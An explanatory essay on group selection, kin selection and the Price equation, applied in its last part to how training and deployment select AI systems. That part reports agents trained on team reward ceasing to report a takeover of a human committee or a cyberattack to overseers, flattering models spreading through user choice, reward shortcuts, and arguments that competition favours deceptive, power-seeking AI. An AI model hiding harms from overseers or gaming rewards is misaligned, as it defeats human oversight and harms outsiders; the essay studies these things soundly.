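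The same essay argues that we probably would not have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees if we had never seen any culture. AI developers, by contrast, can look at humans and see that language, teaching and imitation matter, but this only helps with abilities humans already have. If some combination of skills that no animal has ever had would make AI systems much more capable, developers would have to predict its value or discover it by accident.

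## Selection on individuals and selection on groups

In the earlier examples, a population would gain if everyone imitated or helped, but a lone imitator or helper could do worse than its neighbours. Many biologists once assumed that selection would still produce whatever behaviour suited the group or species.

### Breeding for the good of the species

In 1962, the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued in a book that animals limit their own breeding. He proposed that their displays reveal how crowded an area is, and that they have fewer young when it is crowded, so that they don't exhaust their food and starve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, many ecologists of the time routinely assumed that selection benefits the species, often without realising that selection on individuals doesn't guarantee this. Wynne-Edwards did realise it, and in an interview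 for Web of Stories, John Maynard Smith credited him with seeing that his theory required group selection, in which a trait changes because some groups contribute more offspring than others.

Maynard Smith in 1964 and George Williams in 1966 argued that group selection was possible but usually too weak to matter. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* explains why, using foxes as an example. If some foxes have fewer cubs in order to spare the rabbits, the spared rabbits feed every fox's cubs, including those of foxes that breed as fast as they can. The fast breeders therefore become more common in the group. Foxes also reproduce far more often than groups of foxes split or die out, so the fast breeders usually take over before their group suffers.

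Williams added that apparent restraint often has a simpler explanation. Suppose a bird could lay eight eggs, a quarter of which would survive, or four larger ones, three quarters of which would survive. Laying four gives it three surviving young instead of two, so selection on individuals favours the smaller clutch. A benefit to the group also doesn't prove group selection. In Williams's example, a herd of fast deer escapes wolves well, but each deer may be fast just because slow deer got eaten.

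Selection between whole species is slower still. Ronald Fisher pointed out that few species compete closely with one another and each lasts far longer than an individual. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025) recounts that he allowed one possible exception, sexual reproduction. A female that reproduces without a male passes on all her genes instead of half, which gives her a large immediate advantage. Yet asexual species mostly appear as isolated branches among sexual relatives, which suggests that they tend to die out sooner.

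### Hamilton's rule

Animals do help one another. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that draw a predator's attention to the caller, and worker ants raise the queen's young and have none of their own. In 1964, William Hamilton showed how a gene for such behaviour can spread if the animals that receive the help tend to carry it too. Selection favours helping when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance they are to share a heritable trait. Relatedness is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If an animal can give up one offspring to let another raise three more, selection favours doing this for a full sister (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not for a first cousin (⅛ × 3 = 0.375).

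Gardner derives Hamilton's rule from the Price equation. Suppose animals interact in pairs, and we predict each one's fitness from whether it carries the helping gene and whether its partner does. An animal's own copy of the gene lowers its fitness by C, and a partner's copy raises it by B. If the probability of having a partner with the gene is higher by r for carriers than for non-carriers, carriers have rB − C more offspring on average, and the gene spreads when rB − C is positive.

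Animals don't need to recognise relatives for this to work. If the young settle close to home, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin. Kinship isn't strictly necessary either, since anything that brings carriers of the gene together will do, but in practice it is the most important cause. The evidence for the rule's main prediction is good. In various bird species, for example, birds that help others raise chicks are much more likely to help relatives than unrelated pairs.

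### Helpers in two groups

The Price equation can also be divided by group. If all groups are the same size and offspring copy their parents, then

change in average z = cov(W, Z) + E(cov_j(w, z))

The first term measures selection between groups, where W and Z are a group's average relative fitness and average trait value. In the second term, cov_j is the covariance of fitness and trait value among the members of group *j*, and its average over all groups measures selection within groups.

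We can apply this to the helpers. Everyone has a basic fitness of 10, helping lowers a helper's fitness by 1, and everyone gains 5 times the share of helpers, this time measured within their own group. One group of 100 has 80 helpers and another group of 100 has 20. In the first group, helpers have a fitness of 13 and non-helpers 14. In the second, they have 10 and 11. Helpers have fewer young than non-helpers in both groups, but the first group produces 1,320 young and the second only 1,080.

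| Helpers in the two groups | After one generation | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Overall share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 78.8% and 18.5% | +3.0 points | −1.3 points | 50% → 51.7% |
| 55% and 45% | 53.0% and 42.9% | +0.1 points | −2.1 points | 50% → 48.0% |

In the first row, the share of helpers falls in both groups but rises overall, because more of the next generation comes from the group with more helpers. In the second row, the groups are too similar for this effect to make much difference. Groups of 100 formed at random from a population that is half helpers typically differ about as much as the groups in the second row.

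Hamilton's rule gives the same answers. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, explains that the relatedness of group members equals the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups:

r = V_b / V_t

Here r is the variance between groups, V_b, divided by the total variance, V_t. In the first row these are 0.09 and 0.25, so r is 0.36. Each helper adds a total of 5 to its group's fitness, so rB is 1.8, which is more than the 1 that a helper loses from its own fitness. In the second row r is only 0.01, so rB is 0.05, which is less than 1. Helpers and non-helpers do equally well on average when r is 0.2, which here means groups with about 72% and 28% helpers.

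### Why the gain fades

Suppose the groups with 80% and 20% helpers never mix, and each grows in proportion to its fitness. The overall share of helpers rises for eight generations and reaches 59%. By then most of the population belongs to the group that started with more helpers, so selection between groups has little effect, while non-helpers keep gaining within each group. The overall share is back to 50% after 17 generations and then falls towards zero.

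The groups therefore have to form again, and the new ones must differ as much as the old ones did. Asher quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who says that groups must "'reappear' regularly down the generations" for this kind of selection to have lasting effects. Mixing everyone and dividing them at random into groups of 100 isn't enough. In random groups of four, helpers would increase, but only because each helper gets back a quarter of the benefit it produces, or 1.25. That is more than it gives up by helping, so helping is not a sacrifice.

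In 1964, Maynard Smith described an imaginary population of mice whose arrangement is more favourable to group selection. A single pregnant female founds a colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there for a while, and then all the mice mix and found new colonies. Colonies differ greatly because each has so few founders. But the longer the mice stay in a haystack before mixing, the more time selfish mice have to take over.

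How often groups compete also matters. In one of Frank's models, each individual devotes a fraction *x* of its effort to competing with its neighbours, and *y* is the average fraction in its group. Its fitness is

w = (x/y)(1 − y)^s

An individual's fitness is its success against neighbours multiplied by its group's success against other groups, with the group's success raised to the power *s*. The exponent *s* is how often groups compete compared with individuals, and *r* is the relatedness within a group. Selection leads individuals to put a fraction (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs) of their effort into local competition. With *r* at 0.25, that fraction is 75% if *s* is 1, but 97% if groups compete only a tenth as often.

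*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* reports a simulation with assumptions fairly favourable to altruism. Altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists were twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, groups had 25 members, and migrants replaced 20% of the animals that died. Altruists survived alongside selfish individuals, but doubling either the group size or the fitness loss eliminated the altruists. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar requirements: small groups of close relatives, little migration, and no survivors when a group fails. Most biologists think these conditions rarely occur together in nature, though experimenters can create them.

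### Selecting whole groups of animals

Wade kept flour beetles in separate populations (*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, 1976). Every 37 days he chose which populations would found the next set, favouring large ones in one treatment and small ones in another. The treatments diverged within three or four generations. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

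In Wade's control populations, where selection acted only on individuals, the number of adults fell from more than 200 to about 50. Selecting large groups therefore mostly prevented a decline. Cannibalism may be one reason for the decline, since a beetle that eats others' eggs and larvae gains food and removes competitors. Beetles from the large populations became less cannibalistic, and those from the small ones became more so.

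Wade found that changes in fecundity, development time and body weight contributed to the differences in population size, as did cannibalism. His scoring didn't distinguish populations that were small because their members bred less from those that were small because their members ate the young, and selection produced both effects. Yudkowsky therefore draws the contrast a little too sharply when he treats the cannibalism as a refutation of Wynne-Edwards's picture, in which animals keep their numbers down by restraining their own breeding.

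Breeding from the best individual layers can produce aggressive flocks. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected it as a whole, which produced more peaceful flocks.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs laid per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
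| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from the hens living twice as long, and the rest from faster laying. Mortality in generation 6 was about the same as among the unselected hens (9.1%), but Muir kept those hens in single cages, so the comparison doesn't rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved. Still, the change was very large, and most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

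Group selection thus made hens less harmful to one another and beetles more harmful, because the experimenters selected for different outcomes. A cage could produce many eggs only if its hens left one another alone, since dead hens lay none. Beetle populations were selected for being small, and eating the young helped keep them so.

Goldsby and colleagues studied the conflict between selection on individuals and selection on groups, using 400 groups of self-copying computer programs. Each program could perform one of five tasks, and some tasks let it copy itself faster than others. At regular intervals, the experimenters also copied the groups that performed the most kinds of task. Groups performed an average of 4.5 kinds of task with this group selection and 0.8 without it. When 5% of new programs moved to another group, the average fell from 4.5 to 3.0, and at 20% it fell to about 2. Migration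 weakens group selection because it makes groups more alike.

### One theory or two

Muir's cages held families, so we can say either that selection between cages favoured peaceful families or that peaceful hens helped sisters who carried the same genes. Most theorists who have studied the mathematics conclude that kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same change, as in the helper example. Hamilton himself had seen this by 1975. Maynard Smith complained that the dispute had become about which words to use rather than what the world is like or how to model it.

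Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson reopened the debate in *Nature* in 2010. They argued that inclusive fitness theory holds only under narrow assumptions, such as that the effects of individuals' actions simply add up, and that ordinary models of selection make it unnecessary. They also argued that close relatedness in insect colonies results from social life rather than causing it. They attributed the origin of social life to a nest worth defending and a mutation that kept offspring at home.

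The next year, 137 biologists signed a reply saying that the theory is as general as natural selection and has made many successful predictions, for instance about the ratio of males to females that ant colonies raise. There was also evidence that high relatedness came before workers evolved. William Hughes and colleagues had reported in 2008 that females mated with only one male in the ancestors of all eight lineages of social bees, wasps and ants they studied. The young in such a colony are full siblings, so a female is on average as closely related to them as she would be to her own young (½). Even a small advantage in raising siblings then favours staying as a worker. In 2015, Xiaoyun Liao and colleagues varied relatedness in the model by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson and found that workers evolved more easily when it was higher.

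The mathematical objection has more force. Suppose two partners each gain 6 if both help and nothing otherwise, and helping costs 1. If partners meet at random and a tenth of the population helps, a helper gains 0.6 on average, for a net loss of 0.4. If half the population helps, a helper gains 3 on average, for a net gain of 2. Hamilton's rule is correct at each frequency of helpers if we recalculate B and C, but then it summarises a change that another model has to predict. The rule's defenders answer that the summary still identifies what has to be true for helping to evolve.

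The replies seem right about relatedness in insects. Neither method is wrong as notation, and which is more useful depends on the problem. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) describes cases where dividing selection by group is awkward. A parasitic wasp may lay one male egg and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the siblings compete for food. Kin selection can act on how fiercely they compete, but the male's success has to be measured against other males and the female's against other females, so the pair may have no meaningful fitness.

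Gardner also separates selection between groups from the stronger idea that groups are designed to succeed. Selection between groups happens whenever groups differ in a way that affects their output. But groups look designed to maximise their own fitness only if something almost completely prevents selection within them. Otherwise selection can favour traits that harm the group.

### Teaching as a public good

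Suppose someone in a group of 100 invents a better fish hook and teaches everyone to make it, which raises each member's fitness by 1%. The total gain equals the entire reproduction of one average member, a large benefit for a few days' teaching. But the teacher's fitness rises by the same 1% as everyone else's, so teaching gives the teacher no advantage over the rest of the group. If the time spent teaching lowers the teacher's fitness by 2%, the teacher ends up 2 percentage points behind the others. An inventor who kept the hook secret would have been 1% ahead of them.

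Knowledge shared like this is a public good, meaning that it benefits the whole group, whoever did the work of providing it. Some of it spreads without generosity, because other people can watch a fisherman at work and it would be inconvenient for him to hide his hook. The spread of skills that need patient explanation is harder to account for, and biologists and anthropologists have proposed several reasons why people teach them.

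**Kinship.** By Hamilton's rule, teaching three children is worth 3 × ½ × 1% = 1.5% to the teacher's genes. If average relatedness to the other 99 members is 5%, teaching them all is worth 99 × 0.05 × 1%, or about 5%, which is more than the 2% the teacher loses. This assumes that the group can grow when its members do well. If the fishing ground can support only 100 people, the neighbours' extra children take places from the teacher's relatives, and the advantage disappears.

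Some animals teach their kin. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in 2006 that adult meerkats, which live in family groups, bring pups dead scorpions, then live ones with the sting removed, and finally intact ones. Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa told Barry Hewlett and Luca Cavalli-Sforza that they had learned about 80% of a list of practical skills from their parents. But kinship can't explain all human teaching. In a 2011 study of 32 present-day hunter-gatherer societies, Kim Hill and colleagues found that most members of a residential band were not genetic relatives.

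A teacher can gain through reciprocity if pupils return the favour. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and in experiments by Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson, the amount of food a bat had received from another predicted the amount it gave in return far better than relatedness did. A bat can refuse blood to one that never shares. Reciprocity works less well for knowledge, because a teacher can't take it back and the pupil can pass it on to people who have given the teacher nothing. Masters can avoid part of the problem by having apprentices work for them before teaching them the most valuable skills, but this arrangement suits pairs better than a group of 100.

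Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that prestige comes from an exchange in which learners give experts respect, gifts and help, and experts let learners watch them. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined data from 33 non-industrial societies and found a modest correlation, about 0.19, between men's status and their reproductive success, measured by surviving offspring or other signs. Their measures of status included wealth, hunting skill and political influence, so the result shows that respect can be worth having, but not that teaching earns it. Experts also gain prestige for visible skill, which isn't the same as teaching well, and they might even benefit from holding back the most important step.

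### Customs that spread between groups

A group may have customs of rewarding teachers or punishing people who keep useful discoveries to themselves. If groups with such customs grow faster, win more wars or attract more imitators, the customs may spread, a process called cultural group selection. Migration is one of the main obstacles to genetic group selection because it makes groups genetically more alike. Groups can stay culturally different even when people often move between them, because migrants often adopt local customs and neighbours put pressure on those who don't.

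In 2009, Adrian Bell and colleagues compared genetic differences between neighbouring countries with differences in people's answers to a survey of values. About 0.5% of the genetic variation lay between countries, compared with about 8% of the cultural variation. If we use these shares for r in Hamilton's rule, genetic selection between countries could favour a sacrifice only if the group gained about 200 times what the individual lost, whereas for culture about 12 times would be enough. Survey answers aren't necessarily about helping, so the comparison shows how much room there is for cultural group selection but doesn't show that it happened.

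Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson looked for selection between groups with different customs in ethnographers' records from New Guinea. Depending on the region, about 2% to 31% of local groups died out per generation, usually after defeat in war. The survivors often joined other groups, where they could pick up the local customs. From these rates, they estimated that one beneficial custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its alternatives. That is fast compared with most genetic change but too slow to explain customs that spread within a lifetime. Customs spread faster when people copy successful neighbours, which doesn't require any group to die out.

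The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that "selection" is the wrong word for much of this cultural change. Leaders design laws and armies on purpose, and a society that grows by conquest doesn't produce daughter societies with small random changes. He is right that cultural change involves foresight that natural selection lacks. But planners can be mistaken about which customs will work, and differences in how groups fare can still determine which customs last. Selection among groups could therefore make sharing knowledge normal among people who are mostly not kin, though this argument doesn't show how much of human cooperation arose this way.

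### Genes that spread at their carriers' expense

Conflict between levels also occurs inside organisms. An animal with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its young, but some genes reach more than half. Male house mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, because it disables sperm that don't carry it. Females pass it to the usual half, so it reaches about 70% of carriers' young on average. While rare, it would spread even if carriers had a quarter fewer young than other mice, since 0.75 × 0.7 is 0.525, which is more than the usual 0.5.

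Males with two copies are sterile, which stops the haplotype from taking over completely. In 1962, Richard Lewontin proposed that group selection also keeps it in check. Mice live in small groups, and a group in which every male happens to have two copies will die out. If this is right, selection favours the haplotype among a male's sperm but opposes it among individuals and among groups. (In the Price equation for whole mice, the cheating appears in the transmission term, because the carriers' young have the gene more often than expected.)

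Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own genes. In most plants, these genes reach the next generation through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant makes a few more seeds as a result. Genes in the cell's nucleus travel in both seeds and pollen, and many species have evolved versions of them that restore pollen production.

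Cancer resembles these cases, since tumour cells multiply at the body's expense. But the tumour normally dies with its host, and Gardner argues that its growth isn't natural selection in the strict sense, because its cells contribute no genes to distant generations. A facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass to one another by biting is an exception, because it can outlive any particular devil. Gardner regards it as a separate parasite.

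### How cells became organisms

The human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them leave no descendants in the next generation. Their ancestors were single-celled organisms that reproduced on their own. Biologists call this kind of change a major transition, in which independent units come to reproduce only as parts of a larger one.

The most important step was probably starting each new body from a single cell. All its cells are then genetically identical apart from new mutations, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1 and selection has almost no variation to act on within the body. A skin cell that dies to protect an egg cell helps an almost exact copy of its own genes. If a body grew from a random mixture of cells, the cell lineages that were better at becoming eggs and sperm would spread even if they made poor skin.

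In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported a simple version of the first stage. They grew single-celled yeast in tubes of liquid, let the tubes stand briefly each day, and transferred only what had sunk to the bottom. This favoured clumps, which sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved snowflake-shaped clusters of cells that stayed attached to their parents after dividing. Each cluster is a family, and it reproduces when a branch breaks off. In some lines, more cells then began to die, which created weak points where branches could break, and clusters produced more and smaller offspring. The transition may have been slower in nature, because the experimenters chose which clusters survived and yeast had multicellular ancestors.

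Genetic relatedness can't explain every major transition. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago, and the two were not related. They became one organism because they came to depend on each other and reproduce together, so a mitochondrion that killed its host would usually die too. Selection still favours different traits in mitochondria and their hosts where the two reach the next generation by different routes, as in plants that make pollen.

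## What is selected when AI systems are trained and deployed

Mitochondria can come into conflict with the plant they live in because their genes reach the next generation by a different route. Each training step carries all of a neural network's parameters forward together and adjusts each one by its effect on the same loss, so the parameters lack this source of conflict. Conflict can still arise when developers train several agents at once and reward each for its own results. A different kind of selection occurs when developers and users choose between finished models.

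### One loss for every parameter

A gene like the *t* haplotype can spread while harming the mice that carry it, because the number of copies of a gene can change. A parameter doesn't multiply. The network has one of each before and after a training step, and only the values differ. If *g* is the slope of the loss for one parameter and η is the learning rate, gradient descent changes that parameter by −η*g*, which changes the loss by about −η*g*². For a network with *d* parameters,

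change in loss ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

None of these terms can be positive, so for small steps no parameter moves in a direction that raises the loss.

Larger adjustments can still interfere with each other. Suppose a network's output is *a* + *b*, the correct answer is 2 and both parameters start at 0. The squared error is 4 and both slopes are −4. With a learning rate of 0.5, each parameter rises to 2. Either change alone would have brought the loss to zero, but together they give an output of 4, and the loss is 4 again. The overshoot benefits neither parameter, and a learning rate of 0.25 would have brought the loss to zero in one step.

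Parts of a network do compete in a weaker sense, because one part can remove the error that another would have learned from. In a simple example, the correct answer is always 1, and two features of a picture predict it equally well, a strong colour signal of 2 and a weak shape signal of 1. The network gives colour a weight *a* and shape a weight *b*, so its output is 2*a* + *b*. If both weights start at zero, training ends with *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.2, so colour supplies 80% of the answer and shape 20%. Training then stops strengthening the response to shape because no error is left. An agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors for a similar reason.

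The closest thing to natural selection inside a network may occur in models that divide some layers into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, improves and then receives still more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. The usual result is wasted capacity rather than an expert that gains tokens by making the network worse, because the component that assigns the tokens also learns from the shared loss. Developers usually add a correction that spreads the tokens more evenly. Real conflict between parts requires training them on different losses, which developers sometimes do on purpose, for example by training one network to produce fake images and another to detect them.

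### Individual reward and team reward

With several agents, the outcome depends on whose reward each agent learns from. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a standard public-good game in which each of *n* agents either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by *k* and divides the result equally. If *c* agents contribute, each agent receives

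kc/n, plus 1 if it kept its unit

With *k* at 2, each agent ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of four, an agent gets back only half of the unit it contributes.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of contributing if doing so increases the reward that the algorithm credits to the agent. The table shows the effect of one contribution on that reward:

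| Reward credited to each agent | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | −0.5 | −0.97 |
| The team's total payoff | +1 | +1 |

Training on individual payoffs therefore teaches agents to keep their units, and training on the total teaches them to contribute.

Giving all the agents the same parameters doesn't remove the conflict. A skin cell can die for an egg cell because the two carry nearly the same genes. Agents with identical parameters are just as closely related, but standard reinforcement learning credits each agent's actions with that agent's own reward and doesn't account for the other copies changing in the same way. The copies still learn to keep their units, and each ends up with 1 instead of 2. Crediting every agent with the team's reward favours cooperation, as relatedness does among the cells of a body.

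Team reward makes it harder to tell which agent deserves credit. If the contributions of nine agents vary independently and by equal amounts, one agent's work explains only a ninth of the variation in the team's score. The algorithm then needs roughly nine times as many attempts to tell that agent's good actions from its bad ones. An agent that does nothing on a winning team receives the same reward as its teammates. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem. These agents lose as much reward from their idleness as their teammates do, so they aren't exploiting the team as a non-helper exploits helpers. They stay idle because training has failed to detect the loss.

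One remedy is to add a reward for each agent's own contribution. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this using the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to the score over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Suppose agent A alone would score 0.4, agent B alone 0.2, and both together 1. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.6, and B's is 0.4. A team of nine has 512 subsets, and each extra agent doubles that number, so calculating the exact value soon takes a lot of computation.

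### Language models trained as a team

AI agents can learn useful teamwork without being rewarded individually. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained copies of one 120-billion-parameter model to work as a company, with a chief executive who hires up to eight specialists. The agents wrote to one another on a message board, and the algorithm gave every token from every agent the same credit, based on the company's total reward. Over 200 training steps in 147 environments, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

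After training, the full company scored 39.0% on a test of mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Much of this kind of advantage comes from more computation. Across the benchmarks, a single agent that could write as many tokens as a company achieved about four fifths of the company's gain, though it took about three times as long.

Cooperation did not rise steadily in games the agents had not been trained on. In a public-goods game, agents contributed 49% of their units at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When they could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In another game, eight agents could each take a safe reward or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to try. The share trying for the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward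 more often but did not become more self-interested.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would do something harmful and whether they would report a problem to people outside the company. One scenario resembled the Hugging Face incident. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harm, but reporting changed:

| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
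| Taking control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | At most 7% |
| Joining a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluators | 77% | 0% |
| Signing a false safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 53% |

The last decline wasn't statistically significant, and the figure had dropped below 40% before recovering. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. That would fit the theory, since a team reward gives an agent a reason to help its team but no one else. But they didn't train an agent on its own in the same environments for comparison, so the decline may come from reinforcement learning in general.

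Models that have finished training also respond to how much of a team's benefit they receive. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let an agent either earn 0.35 for itself or give that up and pay a cost *k* to discover a danger facing its partner. The discovery was worth 1 to the pair, and the agent received a share α of this. It gained by helping when

α > 0.35 + k

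This resembles Hamilton's rule, with α in place of relatedness. At a cost of 0.10, an agent gains only if it receives more than 45% of the benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below that boundary and always helped when it was just above. When helping lowered their own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46% of the time and Fable 5 helped 98% of the time, although both correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff. These models were responding to payoffs in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how training on individual payoffs would change them.

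Malenfant also used an optimiser to rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise a score based mostly on team success. Success rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking for dangers on each other's behalf. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the dangerous one. When Malenfant removed this regularity, success fell to 12.5%. A team reward can thus fail to produce cooperation when a shortcut earns the same score.

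### Choosing between whole models

Developers often train several versions of a model, compare them on benchmarks and release one. Users then determine how many copies run by choosing which model to use. Both steps select whole models. Recombination lets natural selection separate a mouse's good kidneys from its poor eyesight, but people who choose a model because it writes good code also get its tendency to flatter them. If developers notice the flattery, they can try to remove it with further training.

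Choosing models by benchmark score also favours luck and anything else that raises the score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten models will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and real quality is 0.8, that model's quality will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.3, its quality will be only about half a standard deviation above the mean.

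Choices that suit each user may also harm users as a group. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each picked one of three language models and told it to be either selfish or collective. The model then wrote a fixed strategy for repeated games such as the public-good game. After four games, each user looked at the results of another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 50% if their payoffs were equal and rose to 73% if the other user's payoff was higher by the largest possible amount. In the larger groups, selfish assistants took over and total payoffs were low. The simulation assumes that users care only about their own results, but real users may also respond to reputation, rules or conscience.

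Successful behaviour can spread through text without any change to a model's parameters. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which language-model agents played a donation game for ten generations. The half of the agents with the higher payoffs survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Selection may not have caused these changes, because new strategies might have tended to differ from old ones in a particular direction regardless of which agents survived. That tendency would be part of the transmission term in the Price equation.

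### Learning at several levels

Selection between models acts on systems that have already learned a great deal, so the result depends on how much of that learning their successors inherit. Frank distinguishes nonheritable from heritable learning. In nonheritable learning, each unit starts with inherited settings θ, and learning changes them to θ + Δθ. Its success depends on the final settings, but it passes on only θ. In heritable learning, it passes on θ + Δθ. If a model starts with a parameter at 2 and learns to set it to 5, its successor starts at 2 if the learning is nonheritable and at 5 if it is heritable.

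Animals that learn without teaching their young are an example of nonheritable learning. Frank also describes an experiment in which networks inherited their starting parameters, their learning rate and the way their performance was measured. Each network then trained by gradient descent. The networks that performed best after training contributed most to the next generation, but their trained parameters were discarded. Over time, such a process finds settings that make learning more effective, whereas heritable learning builds up answers to the particular problems the units have faced.

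A new AI model can inherit both the starting conditions of an earlier model and what that model learned. A developer who trains a new model from scratch using the recipe behind an earlier success keeps the starting conditions but discards the learned parameters. A developer who continues to train the old model keeps both. Developers also pass on some of what a model has learned when they train its successor on text the model wrote.

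When learning is heritable, the Price equation splits the total change in a trait's average into selection between units and learning within them, and the two can have opposite effects. Suppose half of all running copies flatter their users, and the flattering ones attract 20% more use. Selection alone would raise their share to 54.5%. If developers then retrain half of the flattering copies to stop, the share falls to 27%. Retraining can therefore outweigh market selection if developers can detect the trait and want to remove it.

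### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection, because they differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and the more successful ones spread. He expects competition to push companies and governments to hand over more decisions to AI and to adopt whichever agents are most effective. He predicts that these agents will tend to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

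In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI systems meet the conditions but denies that they will therefore be selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to build and release. For example, companies quickly retrain chatbots that encourage suicide. Boudry adds that fierce competition between companies need not make their products aggressive. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. He also argues that even hostile governments don't want weapons that might turn on their owners.

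The airline example is convincing because the customers are themselves at risk, but it is less reassuring about harm to other people. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, selfish assistants spread because they served their own users well while making everyone else worse off. Boudry's other example, nuclear power, became very safe partly because of strict regulation, so it doesn't show that customers' choices are enough to make a technology safe. Breeders also control only the traits they can test, as the tiger's coat example showed.

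Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they competed and reproduced outside human control. They disagree mainly about whether competition will lead people to give up that control. The history of domestication can't settle this, because farmers never gained an advantage over their rivals by giving their animals control of the farm.

### Copies that share the same risks

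Three papers from 2026 present mathematical models of selection among AI systems. None measures which deployed systems spread or why, so their results show what would follow from their stated assumptions.

Brennan and colleagues apply their 80/20 example, described earlier, to copies of one AI agent. The environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the rest, for all copies alike. If each rewarded copy leaves two successors and the others leave none, the results are as follows:

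| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Growth when the task is rewarded | Growth when the rule is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | × 1.16 |
| 100% | 80% | × 2 | × 0 | × 0 |

Always doing the task gives each copy its best chance but wipes out the whole line, on average after five generations. The mixture is a form of bet-hedging. If *p* is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, *f* is the share of copies that do it and each rewarded copy leaves *m* successors, the long-run growth rate is

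log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If people never reward breaking the rule, the best line never breaks it. Reinforcement learning on average reward would not produce the 80/20 mixture, because a copy's average reward keeps rising until the copy always does the task. The mixture evolves only if whole lines survive or die out according to how their copies behave together.

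The model implies that an environment that tests only task completion will select for agents that always put the task first. Brennan and colleagues also show that giving an agent a second objective with a fixed weight does not solve this. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the second objective, even where people never reward that choice. An agent that keeps learning from people's rewards does better, and the more experience it has, the longer later task-only training takes to reverse what it learned. But it learns whatever people reward, whether or not they should reward it.

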